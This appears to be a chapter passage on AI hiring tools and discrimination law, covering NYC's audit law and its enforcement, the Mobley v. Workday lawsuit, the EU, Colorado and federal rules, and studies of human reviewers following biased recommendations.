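The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law* that by mid-September, searches and tips from lawyers had turned up audit results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

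These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some presumably used no such software and others could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover what they used. An employer that gives equal weight to a résumé score, an interview and references can argue that the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion. The score may still greatly affect who is hired. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads applications in the tool's ranking order until she has ten good candidates, the people near the bottom have no chance, yet the employer can say that she made every decision. An outsider can't tell such an employer from one that uses no tool, which is why the title uses the term "null" compliance rather than violations.

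Employers also have a reason to choose the narrow reading. Publishing a bad ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and an employer that publishes nothing attracts attention only if somebody complains. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation. A year without an audit could cost almost $550,000 if the city found out.

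In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, in its first two years. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

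The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. Because all 32 companies had published something, this comparison does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

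The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than answer complaints. Its lack of evidence is a weak defense, since a department that misses most complaints will have little evidence of violations. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt note that it refused to study why it got so few complaints or to set up a way to look for violations without relying on them. The city may get better at checking the audits that employers publish, but employers who publish none face little more risk of enforcement than before.

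### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 on and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggests that no human had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

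Workday answered that discrimination laws apply to employers and that it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue. American discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin (2024) held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers give it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had done this with Workday.

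Lin illustrated the need for the agency theory with a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Without the theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the supplier would not be the employer and the employers would not know about the screening. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. His remaining claims are mostly of disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, which doesn't depend on intent.

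The ruling also distinguishes software that applies an employer's rules from software that forms its own. According to the complaint, Workday's software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". If an employer writes a filter that rejects anyone without a degree and the software just runs it, the employer remains the obvious party to sue. If the software works out for itself who is suitable, its supplier has taken over some of the judgment. Under this theory, suppliers of software that learns its own rules therefore face more legal risk than suppliers of software that employers fill with their own rules.

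In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The legal standard for this first step is low. Employers usually ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence, and the judge then examines much more closely whether its members belong together (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Most of the rulings in 2026 favored the applicants:

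- On March 6, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal law doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over a rule's unequal effect by age. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, points out that courts have accepted such claims for years. Lin did dismiss some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to try again.
- On June 22, she restored the California claims, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its headquarters there, wherever the applicant lives. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had never asked permission to add it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.
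- In early July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case was over, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

The June ruling also revived the disability claim, which now relies on proxies for illness. One plaintiff has asthma and has had cancer, and in March Lin had seen nothing to suggest that the software could detect either. The amended complaint alleges that the tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave. Lin allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove this but did not decide whether it is true.

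Workday calls the claims false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability." This defense again relies on fairness through unawareness, but qualifications can reveal protected traits. Mobley's résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College. Morehouse is a historically Black college for men, and the year indicates his approximate age, so both details could act as proxies. The plaintiffs have to establish that Workday's tools gave weight to such details.

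By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs had asked to represent much larger classes for their other claims. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and dissolve the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. The company says that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, recruiters make the decisions, and no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not.

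The argument about who was scored is serious, because the tool can't have harmed anyone it never assessed. The comparison of employers is weaker. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer, with or without AI, so we would expect similar stories from both sets of employers even if the tools were biased. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants did worse than younger ones at the 112 employers but not at the others. However, the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age or give an opinion on cause.

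Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Every ruling so far has concerned which claims the law allows, and when deciding a motion to dismiss, the judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

### New duties in Europe, and mixed signals in the United States

The European Union's AI Act imposes its duties earlier, before anyone applies for a job. It classes software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The company that develops such a system must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. It may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so, but only under strict conditions.

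The developer must also state what the data is supposed to measure. That requirement could have caught Optum's mistake, because someone would have had to write down that medical spending stood for illness. The Act does not limit differences between groups, so a company could comply and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6. New York's law, by contrast, requires an audit to calculate the impact ratio but not to explain what caused it.

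People must oversee high-risk systems during use. They have to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to ignore or reverse its output. Employers must assign this task to people with the necessary training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring software, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

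Colorado has retreated further. In 2024 it passed a law requiring companies that make or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and a chance to ask for human review.

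Other states have kept discrimination as the legal test. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and requires employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defense against a discrimination claim. The judge in the humanities ruling applied a similar principle when she refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

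The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the discrimination laws, supported Mobley early in his case and cited its own guidance on software in hiring. It later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority, arguing that such claims push employers to balance their hiring by race. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

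Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley is doing. But they now have to pay for the lawyers and experts themselves. That matters most in cases about learned rules, because the evidence is inside a company's software and probably nobody intended to discriminate.

### Whether human reviewers correct a biased tool

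Much of this law assumes that a human decision maker is a safeguard. New York exempts a tool if human judgment counts for more than the tool's output, Workday argues in its defense that recruiters make the decisions, and both the European and the new Colorado rules rely on human review. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people deliberately biased recommendations.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Names and memberships signaled whether each candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the qualified candidates had résumés of similar quality. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose the groups at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored it too in up to 90% of cases. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this result as a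 reason to test models before employers use them for advice.

Suppose a recruiter chooses 100 times between a white candidate and an equally good one from another group, and the tool recommends the white candidate every time. If she follows it 90% of the time, the highest rate in the experiment, the impact ratio for the other group is 10/90 = 0.11. Without her review it would have been zero, so the review barely helped. People followed the tool less often when its bias was milder.

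Participants chose candidates at equal rates without AI, so they took this preference from the tool. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

The participants were recruited online and had no career or company at stake. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) instead tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers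 concluded that professionals needed guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

Human review seems to have worked better in Michigan, where investigators checked some of the computer's fraud findings. An investigator can look up what a claimant earned, whereas a recruiter who prefers one of two good résumés has nothing to check her choice against. She also sees only one vacancy at a time, so each recommendation of a white candidate may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone counts several hundred of them. An employer that relies on its recruiters to catch bias would need to count both the tool's recommendations and the recruiters' final choices to find out whether the recruiters had changed anything.
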